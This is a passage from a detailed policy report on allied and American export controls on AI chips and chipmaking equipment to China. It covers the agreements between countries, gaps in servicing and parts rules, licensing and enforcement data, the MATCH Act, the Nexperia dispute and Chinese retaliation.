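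There is little sign that the clause has had much effect. Malaysia introduced its permit requirement for American AI chips three months before the agreement. American officials seem to consider the promise insufficient, since they included Malaysia in their new licence requirement of November 2026.

### The agreements compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Agreement | Members | Legal status | Does it name controlled goods? | Monitoring or penalty |
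|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 equipment understanding | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Unpublished | Unknown; the national rules that followed do | None known |
| Trade and Technology Council, export-control group | United States, EU | Political | No | Meetings of officials until about 2024; no penalty |
| Chip 4 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Informal talks | No | None |
| Camp David cooperation | United States, Japan, South Korea | Political | No | Exchanges between enforcement agencies; no penalty |
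| G7 statements | Seven countries, with the EU | Political | Not for China | None for chip controls on China |
| Quad principles and chip memorandum | United States, Japan, India, Australia | Political | No | None |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Political | No | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten Pax Silica members | Political | Broad categories only | Five working groups; no penalty |
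| Trade statements with Britain, India and the EU | Each with the United States | Political | No | No specific penalty for export controls |
| Trade agreement with Malaysia | United States, Malaysia | Binding once in force | By reference to American controls | Consultation, then possible tariffs |

### Are small groups a better route?

One argument for small groups is their speed. Japan's equipment controls took effect six months after the January 2023 understanding and the Dutch controls after seven, which is fast by Wassenaar's standards. A small group can also consist of just the countries that make a particular product. To control etching machines, for example, the United States mainly needs Japan's cooperation.

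But the membership of most of the groups doesn't match the supply chain very well. The next table shows which of the five main suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment take part in each group.

| Group | United States | Japan | Netherlands | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trade and Technology Council | Yes | No | Through the EU | No | No |
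| Chip 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Camp David | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| G7 | Yes | Yes | Through the EU | No | No |
| Quad | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Endorses the principles |
| San Francisco Declaration | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Pax Silica comes closest to including all five, but it has done so by asking little of its members. Many of the others supply minerals, energy or money. Including them makes sense for building new supply chains, but it brings in governments with no chipmaking equipment to control. In its critical assessment *Pax Silica*, the Washington think tank CEPA finds the criteria for joining unclear and the commitments vague. CEPA also doubts that a government with an "America First" policy can reassure its partners that they will benefit.

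Singapore has reason to share that doubt. It signed the original declaration, whose signatories promised to try to give trusted partners access to AI technology, and then the San Francisco Declaration. Four days after it signed the second, the new American licensing rule for AI chips going to Singapore took effect. Membership did not protect Singapore from the rule, though it may still help the country negotiate better terms.

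A binding treaty would not necessarily solve these problems. Two countries adopted detailed controls after the 2023 understanding, even though it may have no legal force. The agreement with Malaysia contains the firmest language but has produced no known new control. Legal status seems to have mattered less than how specific the request was and whether the government already had the power and the will to act on it.

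Political promises depend heavily on who is in office. The Trade and Technology Council faded after the Biden administration left. By mid-2025, all three leaders who had met at Camp David were out of power. But the Dutch and Japanese equipment controls outlasted changes of government in both countries because ministers had written them into national law, where they stay in force unless a successor decides to remove them.

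## Where do allied rules on chipmaking equipment, and their enforcement, fall short?

An advanced Chinese factory can obtain Dutch or Japanese machines lawfully, either because no rule covers the sale or because officials approved it. It can also obtain them through a breach that nobody detects or punishes. These problems need different remedies, though critics of the allies often treat them as one failure. Governments can reduce lawful sales by controlling more goods and services or approving fewer licences, but they need investigators to stop buyers who lie.

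### Servicing machines that are already in China

Chipmaking machines drift out of adjustment as their parts wear, and every idle hour costs the factory money. ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore keep engineers at customers' factories full time, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. On a DUV immersion machine, a repair goes roughly like this:

1. Sensors or test wafers reveal a problem, such as a weakening laser or patterns that no longer line up.
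2. Engineers stop the machine and replace the worn parts. One is the excimer laser that produces the 193-nanometre light, which usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan.
3. They print test patterns, measure the errors, and adjust the lens, the wafer stage and the software.
4. They check more test wafers before the factory resumes production.

Calibration matters most for advanced chips that need several exposures per layer. If a machine's alignment error grew from 1.6 to 4 nanometres, a factory making these chips would start losing some to defects, while one that prints each layer of an older chip in a single exposure might barely notice.

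Some experts think China's imported chipmaking machines would all stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and Chinese factories could employ them directly. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, although Beijing RSLaser might supply some lasers and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of other components. Controls on parts would therefore probably be more effective than controls on servicing labour.

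ChinaTalk also writes that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines they could no longer sell. This omits a Dutch licensing requirement. Since September 2023, exporters have needed a Dutch licence for specially designed parts, software and technology for listed machines, according to *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (Dassen and Klever, 2024), a set of parliamentary questions with the trade minister's answers. When the government listed the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i a year later, their parts came under control too. The Taipei Times reported that this included parts for machines ASML had already sold.

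*ASML faces more restrictions in China* (Van Gerven, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences for servicing its best immersion machines expire at the end of 2024. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, replied to parliament that requiring a licence doesn't mean officials will refuse one. ASML was still servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories in 2026, so officials have presumably kept approving at least some of this servicing.

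Japanese law has a wider gap. Allen and Goldston found that it restricts services involving no controlled goods only if they are linked to weapons of mass destruction. The table shows how the rules generally apply at an advanced Chinese factory.

| Task | ASML | Tokyo Electron | Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair without controlled parts or know-how | No licence | No licence | US licence |
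| Specially designed parts for a listed machine | Dutch licence | Japanese licence if METI's specifications cover the part | US licence |
| Ordinary parts on no control list | No licence unless there is a weapons link | No licence unless there is a weapons link | US licence |
| Controlled software and technical data | Dutch licence | Japanese licence | US licence |

ASML and Tokyo Electron may also need an American licence for parts they ship from the United States. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for several such licences to supply its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. American officials had approved none of the applications examined in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report treats the applications as a sign that ASML was trying to meet these chipmakers' full maintenance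 needs, but they also show that ASML asked for permission where American law required it.

The MATCH Act would put much of this servicing under a presumption of denial. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the bill's restrictions went "far, far too far", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

### Components for Chinese toolmakers

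Chinese companies can also build their own machines from foreign parts. A deposition machine, for example, needs vacuum pumps, valves, gas-flow controllers and power supplies. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from outside suppliers, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

Dutch and Japanese controls cover some parts designed for listed machines, but they usually don't cover a valve that fits many kinds of equipment. An American supplier may need a licence to sell that valve to a Chinese toolmaker, while a German or Japanese competitor usually doesn't.

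The committee wants the United States to control important components and update the list every year with advice from industry. Controls would be easiest for parts with very few makers. Chinese toolmakers can't buy optics as good as those from Zeiss, and the committee reports that they have turned to less efficient designs. Ordinary valves are harder to control, because an order from a toolmaker can look just like one from a drug factory. Restricting exports to named Chinese toolmakers would address that problem, but export control law gives EU governments no power to do so.

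Used equipment is another source of parts. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine partly from components of older ASML machines, some of them bought on secondary markets. A government that licenses only new machines and official spare parts can miss this trade.

### Machines bought for older plants

Factories that make 28-nanometre chips use many of the same machines as those that make 7-nanometre chips. American officials have restricted much of this shared equipment only for particular Chinese companies and advanced factories. Other Chinese plants could therefore buy it freely, and might later pass it on to the restricted ones.

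Lithography machines are hard to move secretly. They weigh many tonnes and need specialists to reinstall and calibrate them, so ASML would have a good chance of noticing. Cleaning and etching machines are easier to move, and Japanese licensing generally stops applying once they have left Japan.

A chipmaker can sometimes use a machine in a less restricted building for advanced production without moving it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that a bridge for carrying wafers connected two SMIC buildings in Shanghai, only one of which American officials treated as an advanced factory. If wafers can cross the bridge, a machine in the other building can do one step of an advanced process.

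It is unclear how often Chinese chipmakers divert equipment to advanced production. The House Select Committee on the CCP writes that they "could be diverting" the NXT:1980i in this way, but it documents no specific transfer. It recommends regular factory inspections by the toolmakers and location tracking in suitable machines.

ASML (2025) told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that suppliers can't judge for themselves whether a Chinese chipmaker falls under export controls, and that governments decide whom they may supply. A supplier can't see a customer's military contracts, but its engineers regularly work inside the factory, so it is well placed to notice when a machine has been moved.

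### The rush to buy before the rules took effect

Buyers usually get some warning of export controls. The Dutch trade minister announced new controls in March 2023, nearly six months before they took effect. ASML then received licences to keep shipping the newly controlled machines to China until the end of the year.

Chinese purchases rose sharply over this period. The table combines figures from the industry association SEMI, ASML's annual reports and the Select Committee.

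| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of new chipmaking equipment in China, all suppliers | $28.3 billion | $36.6 billion | $49.6 billion |
| ASML's revenue from China | €2.9 billion | €7.3 billion | €10.2 billion |
| China's share of the DUV immersion machines ASML sold | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| China's share of the dry lithography machines ASML sold | 36% | 52% | 64% |

The clearest sign that buyers were working around the rules is the shift in Chinese orders towards ASML's NXT:1980i lithography machine, which the company could still sell to older Chinese plants without a licence until September 2024. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

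Stockpiling explains only part of the increase. ASML said it had previously filled fewer than half of its Chinese customers' orders, and that delays by customers elsewhere had freed machines for China. China was also building many factories for older chips. The sales figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

ASML's reliance on China has since fallen. China provided 33 per cent of its revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026, according to a question in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). But machines already delivered can run for many years, and governments can now affect them mainly through controls on parts and servicing.

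### What the Select Committee found

A US House committee spent 11 months collecting sales data from five companies: the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, plus ASML and Tokyo Electron. They make an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment. In their 2024 financial years they sold $38 billion of machines and services to China, which was 39 per cent of their combined revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. China's share of revenue reached 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron and 36 per cent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

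The committee then looked at sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that limits American investment, or on a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, along with their known affiliates. A company can therefore count as restricted even if a toolmaker needs no licence to supply it.

In 2024, the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million to companies that were on one of these lists at the time, 56 per cent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, together more than three times what the two had sold in 2022.

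Foreign companies seem to have gained from American restraint, but these numbers overstate how much business they took from American ones. ASML made about 70 per cent of the foreign sales, and no American company makes lithography machines that compete with its main products. Tokyo Electron's sales are better evidence of that shift, because it competes directly with the American firms.

American companies also sold heavily to customers that officials restricted later. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all companies on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee says Lam may have redirected sales to substitutes for its restricted customers. Officials added SwaySure, for example, to the Entity List only in December 2024. Much of this gap arose because American officials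 were slow to identify buyers, so allied governments couldn't have closed it by copying the American list.

The data cover financial years that don't match across companies, and the committee had to assume that the companies' figures were accurate. It also converted euros at $1.14 for every year, but the average rate in 2024 was about $1.08, so ASML's dollar sales for that year look roughly 5 per cent too high. These problems don't change the overall pattern. Early figures for 2025 show ASML and Tokyo Electron selling less to restricted companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022.

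Each of the five companies told the committee that it had complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The committee did not look for violations and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* also describes the $38 billion of purchases as legal. The committee concluded that governments should control equipment sales to all of China instead of only to selected Chinese companies.

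### What officials have approved and refused

The most detailed public figures on licences for chipmaking equipment come from the United States. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained two toolmakers' licence applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates, but did not name the toolmakers.

| | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned without a decision | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
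| One toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | 196 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Another toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 | 66 | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

Officials approved 56 per cent of the first company's applications and 59 per cent of the second's. Among applications that were either approved or denied, the approval rates were 83 and 89 per cent.

Those rates partly follow from the policy officials set when they put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. They presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and considered everything else case by case. The committee thinks the approvals very likely did not include advanced equipment, but its data don't identify the machines. In any case, the figures weaken the claim that only allied governments have kept supplying SMIC.

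Less is known about Dutch decisions. The government issued 898 individual and global licences worth about €34 billion in 2024, up from 855 worth nearly €21 billion in 2023, but these totals cover all dual-use goods and destinations. In early 2024, then trade minister Geoffrey van Leeuwen told parliament that the government had granted several licences for advanced chipmaking equipment for China, as Sterling reported for Reuters.

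Van Leeuwen did not explain why the government had granted one licence and then withdrawn part of it. The withdrawal covered the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i and affected "a small number of customers in China", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked ASML to cancel some shipments of these machines before the licence ran out. Chinese customers thus continued to receive controlled machines with Dutch permission for several months, until the government withdrew it.

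It is unclear whether the published Dutch figures are complete. In January 2025, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint said that the government had left most of ASML's sales to China out of its public data since September 2023, and that the foreign ministry had confirmed this. Later that year, the ministry told NOS that its lists contained every licence it had issued, including those for China (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2025). The ministry may have changed its practice in between, or the two statements may refer to different lists. Outsiders therefore can't reliably calculate a refusal rate for ASML from the published figures.

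In April 2026 the Select Committee's chair, John Moolenaar, warned that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). If these are immersion machines on the Dutch or EU list, ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. Approving the sales would be consistent with the government's stated policy. Sjoerdsma told parliament in May that export control "is not an export ban" (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma).

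Germany, Japan and South Korea appear to publish no approval and refusal figures specifically for chipmaking equipment going to China. The EU's totals don't list this equipment separately either.

### How enforcement compares

Enforcement officials have two main ways to find a breach. They can audit the exporter's records at home, or visit the buyer and check that the goods are where they should be.

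The United States does the most checking abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security posts officers in several countries and carried out about 1,500 checks on buyers worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, covering all kinds of goods. It needs the commerce ministry's cooperation to check buyers in China. Since October 2022, the United States has been able to restrict a Chinese company if China's government blocks a check for 60 days, and can add the company to the Entity List after another 60. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, including those who write rules and process licences.

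Allied governments rely more on exporters' records and buyers' written statements about how they will use the goods. Germany inspects some exported weapons after delivery, but that programme doesn't cover chipmaking machines. None of the four allied governments compared below appears to publish how many of its staff check exports of this equipment, or how many Chinese factories they visit.

The table gives the main penalties for exporting dual-use goods without a licence. Higher ones can apply to sanctions breaches.

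| Country | Maximum penalties | A notable case |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Six years in prison; in serious cases, company fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover | Three years in prison in 2025 for a Russian former ASML engineer who passed chip technology to Russia |
| Germany | Usually five years in prison, or more for organised offences | Arrests in 2024 over the alleged unlicensed export of a special laser to China |
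| Japan | Seven years in prison, or ten for goods linked to weapons of mass destruction; company fines of up to ¥1 billion or five times the goods' value | A failed prosecution of the machinery maker Ohkawara Kakohki |
| South Korea | Five years in prison or a fine of three times the goods' value, with higher limits for intended proliferation; export restrictions of up to three years | Customs detections of 243 billion won in illegal strategic exports in five months of 2026 |
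| United States | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation; civil fines of up to twice the transaction's value | About $252 million from Applied Materials in 2026 |

The Applied Materials case is the clearest known breach involving machines for an advanced Chinese chipmaker. American officials found that in 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials had used its South Korean subsidiary to send SMIC ion implanters, which alter a wafer's electrical properties, without the necessary licence. The machines were worth about $126 million, and the company paid the maximum civil fine. Most other recent American prosecutions over AI hardware have concerned smuggled chips.

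No Dutch or Japanese toolmaker is publicly known to have been penalized for illegally sending listed equipment to an advanced Chinese factory. This could mean that they follow the rules, that officials miss violations, or that cases end privately. Dutch and Japanese law also allows many sales that would be illegal for an American company, so their firms have fewer rules to break.

The Ohkawara case shows that enforcement can also go too far. In 2020, Japanese police arrested three executives over exports of spray dryers, which turn liquids into powder, to China and South Korea. The police believed the machines met the specification for equipment that could help make biological weapons. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021, after one of the men had died. In 2025, the Tokyo High Court found that the investigation had been illegal and awarded about ¥166 million in compensation. Investigators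 of chipmaking equipment exports also have to prove that a machine meets a detailed technical specification.

South Korea's recent expansion of enforcement has been the most visible. Its customs service set up a task force in February 2025, added investigation units in Incheon, Busan and Seoul that December, and created a permanent investigation division in February 2026, according to Yoon & Yang. From January to May 2026, it detected trade-security violations worth 770.3 billion won, more than in all of 2025. Illegal exports of strategic items made up 243 billion won of this. The increase may reflect more investigators as well as more crime, and the figures don't show how much of the total involved chips or chipmaking machines.

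South Korean courts frequently impose suspended sentences or fines, even in large cases, according to *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), a review of recent judgments by the law firm Yulchon. The law allows five years in prison, but that may do little to deter exporters who expect lighter sentences.

The most serious recent allegation against an allied company remains unproven. In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied that one had reached the country (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant upkeep, so a buyer would struggle to hide a working one from ASML, though smuggling individual parts would be easier.

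Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, told parliament in July that Dutch authorities then had no grounds for enforcement action. He would not say whether the United States had shared evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether Dutch investigators examined the claim and rejected it or received nothing to examine.

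## Why do allied governments hold back?

Allied governments still approve some sales to China that many members of the US Congress want to stop, and they leave many goods uncontrolled. Tighter rules would cost their companies revenue and might provoke China. These governments also have reason to doubt that the United States will keep to its own policy, and some don't share the aim of slowing China's whole chip industry. They also object to American jurisdiction over their companies, but they would have most of these concerns even if Washington asked for their cooperation without claiming that jurisdiction.

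### What companies earn in China

| Company | China's share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 33 per cent | 2025 |
| ASML | About 20 per cent (company forecast) | 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | 44 per cent | 2024 financial year |
| Samsung | About a fifth, including products other than chips | 2024 |
| SK Hynix | About 30 per cent | First half of 2024 |

China's share of Samsung's and SK Hynix's sales has probably fallen since 2024, because American companies have bought so much high-bandwidth memory. Both companies also have large factories in China that depend on American permission, so they have more at stake there than their sales.

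China's share of ASML's machine sales varies widely between quarters, so a single quarter's figure can mislead. The share rose from 27 to 42 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to The Edge Singapore. By the first quarter of 2026 it had dropped to 19 per cent, according to *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila.

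Opponents of tighter controls argue that losing Chinese sales would leave companies with less money for research, which would weaken the technological lead the controls are meant to protect. This is hard to accept for ASML, whose sales elsewhere are expected to grow by much more than its Chinese sales fall. In July 2026, ASML expected total sales of €43–45 billion for the year (ASML 2026). At the midpoint, its Chinese sales would fall from about €10.8 billion in 2025 to about €8.8 billion, while its sales elsewhere would rise from about €22 billion to €35 billion. South Korea alone provided 43 per cent of ASML's sales in the second quarter (Quartz 2026).

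ASML made a profit of €4.96 billion in the third quarter (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). A year earlier, ASML (2025) had expected to spend about €1.2 billion a quarter on research. At that rate, one quarter's profit, which is already net of research spending, would cover a full year of research.

ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 also falls short of demand, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). If Dutch officials block the export of a machine to China, another customer may well buy it, provided they want the same model. ASML can't replace lost revenue from servicing in this way, because the machines it services are already in China.

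JPMorgan analysts estimate that the MATCH Act could leave ASML's revenue 10 per cent below projections and its earnings per share about 12 per cent below (Pascoe, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, 2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has given a higher figure of 14–15 per cent of revenue for a full ban on servicing (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

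ASML's revenue from servicing machines in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or about 3 per cent of its expected 2026 sales. Dassen's figure therefore presumably includes new machines that Chinese customers wouldn't buy without maintenance. Even so, a 15 per cent cut to the 2026 forecast would leave ASML with sales of about €37 billion, more than its 2025 sales of €32.7 billion.

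The research argument is stronger for Tokyo Electron. Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC already make etching and deposition machines, so customers that Tokyo Electron loses may never return, and their money would help fund Chinese rivals' research. Demand for AI chips could also weaken, and then neither Tokyo Electron nor ASML could count on other buyers to replace China.

### Would tighter controls create Chinese rivals?

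Dassen also argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. In October 2026, he said it might lead Chinese companies to copy Western technology illegally sooner, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). That month, ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet said Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

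The two statements can both be true. Chinese chipmakers would have more reason to put up with inferior domestic machines if a ban stopped them from buying from ASML. But Fouquet's remark suggests that any replacement is far off. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry figure, expects domestic lithography machines to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

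John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, thinks China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market whatever the Netherlands does. If he is right, continued sales only delay ASML's loss of the market. China's government already requires chipmakers to buy much of their equipment from domestic suppliers. That supports his view of China's intentions, but it isn't evidence that China will succeed in lithography.

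### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia is a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars and other products. In December 2024, American officials put its parent, Wingtech, on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. On 30 September 2025, they published the Affiliates Rule, which extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, including Nexperia.

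At about the same time, the Dutch government used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October, Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, lost his post, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. But according to *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026), court documents show that Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might escape the American restrictions if it removed Zhang.

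China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips. More than 70 per cent of them are assembled, tested or packaged in China, so the Dutch company couldn't deliver many finished products even though it made its silicon in Europe. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close. China began to ease the block on 1 November, after a truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, but European carmakers had no workaround for the shortage until January 2026.

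The Dutch government later withdrew its intervention as a gesture of goodwill, but the fight over the company moved to the courts:

- **By 1 September 2026:** A court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets held by Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).
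- **Early November:** Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese arm for $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). It alleges that they built a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the allegations.
- **Mid-November:** An Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

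Court-appointed officials still oversee Nexperia. They plan to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the company, but the officials deny planning a split.

The affair shows how much damage China can do with cheap goods that few politicians had heard of. It is weaker evidence about export controls on chipmaking equipment, because China was reacting to the seizure of a Chinese-owned company rather than to a Dutch licensing rule.

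### What set off China's other measures

| Date | Chinese measure | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, for all destinations | Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium and germanium to the United States | New American chip controls, one day earlier |
| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths, for all destinations | American tariffs |
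| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, covering some goods made abroad | The American Affiliates Rule |
| January 2026 | Ban on certain dual-use exports to Japan | The Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan |

Only the first of these measures was plausibly a response to allied equipment controls. China makes nearly all the world's raw gallium, which is used in radar and power chips. It announced the licences on 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first equipment rule. There is no public sign of a comparable response to the rules the Dutch added in September 2024 and April 2025, or to those Japan added in May 2025.

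China's rare-earth controls were a response to American actions, but they also affected allies. The Edge Singapore reported that ASML, which needs rare earths to build its machines, was bracing for disruption in October 2025. China then paused the October controls under its truce with the United States. Europeans had little say in either the dispute that hurt them or the truce that helped them.

Since 6 January 2026, China has banned exports of dual-use items to Japan's military or for military use, and Chinese officials can block sales to civilian companies that might help Japan's armed forces. The goods include tungsten, molybdenum, rare-earth magnets, sensors and lasers, according to Mondaq. Companies in other countries can face penalties for passing such goods on to Japan. For example, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Japanese firm could break Chinese law by shipping Chinese magnets to a defence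 contractor in Nagoya.

The dispute began in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response. The ban therefore stems from her remark rather than from Japan's chip controls. But it could still hurt the toolmakers those controls cover if Chinese officials decided that a company's civilian and defence work overlapped. Japanese ministers have to consider that risk before they add more machines to their control list.

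Allied governments have good reason to fear Chinese retaliation, but holding back on chip controls gives them only limited protection, because China can still restrict their supplies over other disputes, such as tariffs, Taiwan or a company takeover. Still, China might have retaliated more often if the Netherlands and Japan had copied every American rule, though there is no way to know.

Tan proposes that allies respond to Chinese pressure together. They could have responded to a Chinese halt on Nexperia's exports, for instance, by restricting machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts at the same time. The United States and the EU each take about 15 or 16 per cent of China's exports, so they could do more damage together than alone. Tan accepts that the threat would work only if every member took part. A government whose carmakers were about to close factories would have a strong reason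 to settle early, as the Dutch government did.

### American chip sales to China

American officials have loosened some controls on Nvidia's processors while asking allies to restrict more. In April 2025 they began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits. They reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. The administration later allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

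The H20 has a total processing performance score of about 2,400, and the H200 scores nearly 16,000. Japan's and the EU's control lists cover processors starting at 6,000, so the United States now approves sales of the H200 even though it scores well above its allies' threshold.

The sales also involve allied technology. TSMC needs ASML's EUV machines to make the H200, as Tan points out, and the Netherlands gave up selling those machines to China. Dassen similarly complained, according to Nieuws.nl, that the MATCH Act would ban equipment whose technology is already eleven years old, while China imports considerable numbers of 3- and 4-nanometre chips.

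American officials could defend allowing some chip sales to China while blocking the machines that make chips. A processor becomes outdated within a few years, and officials can refuse the next shipment, but a lithography machine can print chips for decades. Members of the Trump administration have also argued that selling some processors keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

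But Dutch ministers could use the same argument to defend selling and servicing DUV machines, since this keeps Chinese factories dependent on ASML. They also see that American policy lets Nvidia earn money in China, with a share for the US Treasury, while the MATCH Act would cost ASML sales. Since January 2026, American officials have reviewed H200 sales case by case, much as Dutch officials review applications from ASML.

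The United States has tightened some of its rules while loosening others, so an ally could fairly call its policy unpredictable. In November 2026 it restricted the renting of AI chips to Chinese companies. The same rule gives chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a design from an unapproved customer isn't a controlled AI processor, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The Affiliates Rule

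Under the Affiliates Rule, if a listed Chinese group owned 60 per cent of a German component maker, an American supplier would need a licence to sell the German firm goods it could previously have sold without one. European companies suddenly had to find out who owned their customers and suppliers.

The rule closes a gap that lets a listed company trade through a subsidiary with a different name. But American officials introduced it with little coordination and then used it as leverage in negotiations. They suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, less than six weeks after publishing it, in a deal that also paused China's rare-earth controls. By then the Dutch government had taken over Nexperia and European carmakers had lost their chip supply.

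The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. China matched this by suspending its export restrictions on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

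Timing is part of the problem for allies. A government can take many months to write a rule, consult companies and train customs officers. An ally that began copying the Affiliates Rule in October 2025 would have faced Chinese anger over a measure that the United States had stopped applying by mid-November. Nobody outside the American and Chinese governments can tell whether the rule will return in January or the two countries will extend the truce again.

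### Judging each buyer or slowing an industry

Dutch officials ask whether a particular sale creates a security risk. Supporters of the MATCH Act ask whether it makes China's chip industry stronger.

Suppose a Chinese factory that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars wants to buy an immersion lithography machine. A Dutch licensing official would look at the factory's owners, customers and military links. If these seemed harmless, the official could approve the sale, perhaps on condition that the machine stays at that factory. A supporter of the American bill would refuse the sale, because the machine could make much finer chips by exposing each layer several times, and the buyer's plans might change in five years.

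The Dutch approach of targeted licensing restricts less trade and lets China keep buying equipment for ordinary products. It also suits laws that base controls on security risks, not on a rival's economic strength. IO+ reports that the Dutch government prefers this approach because it thinks controls work best when several countries cooperate voluntarily.

The weakness of judging each sale by its buyer is that officials often can't know enough about the buyer. Chinese policy encourages civilian companies to support the armed forces, and Dutch officials have few ways to inspect a factory in China after a sale. The American approach needs less information because it depends less on who the buyer is. Its supporters also worry about a different danger, a rival's overall capacity to train and run AI models, which even a purely commercial factory can increase.

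IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) quotes FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calling DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in China, and Huawei depends on chips made with them for its Ascend AI processors.

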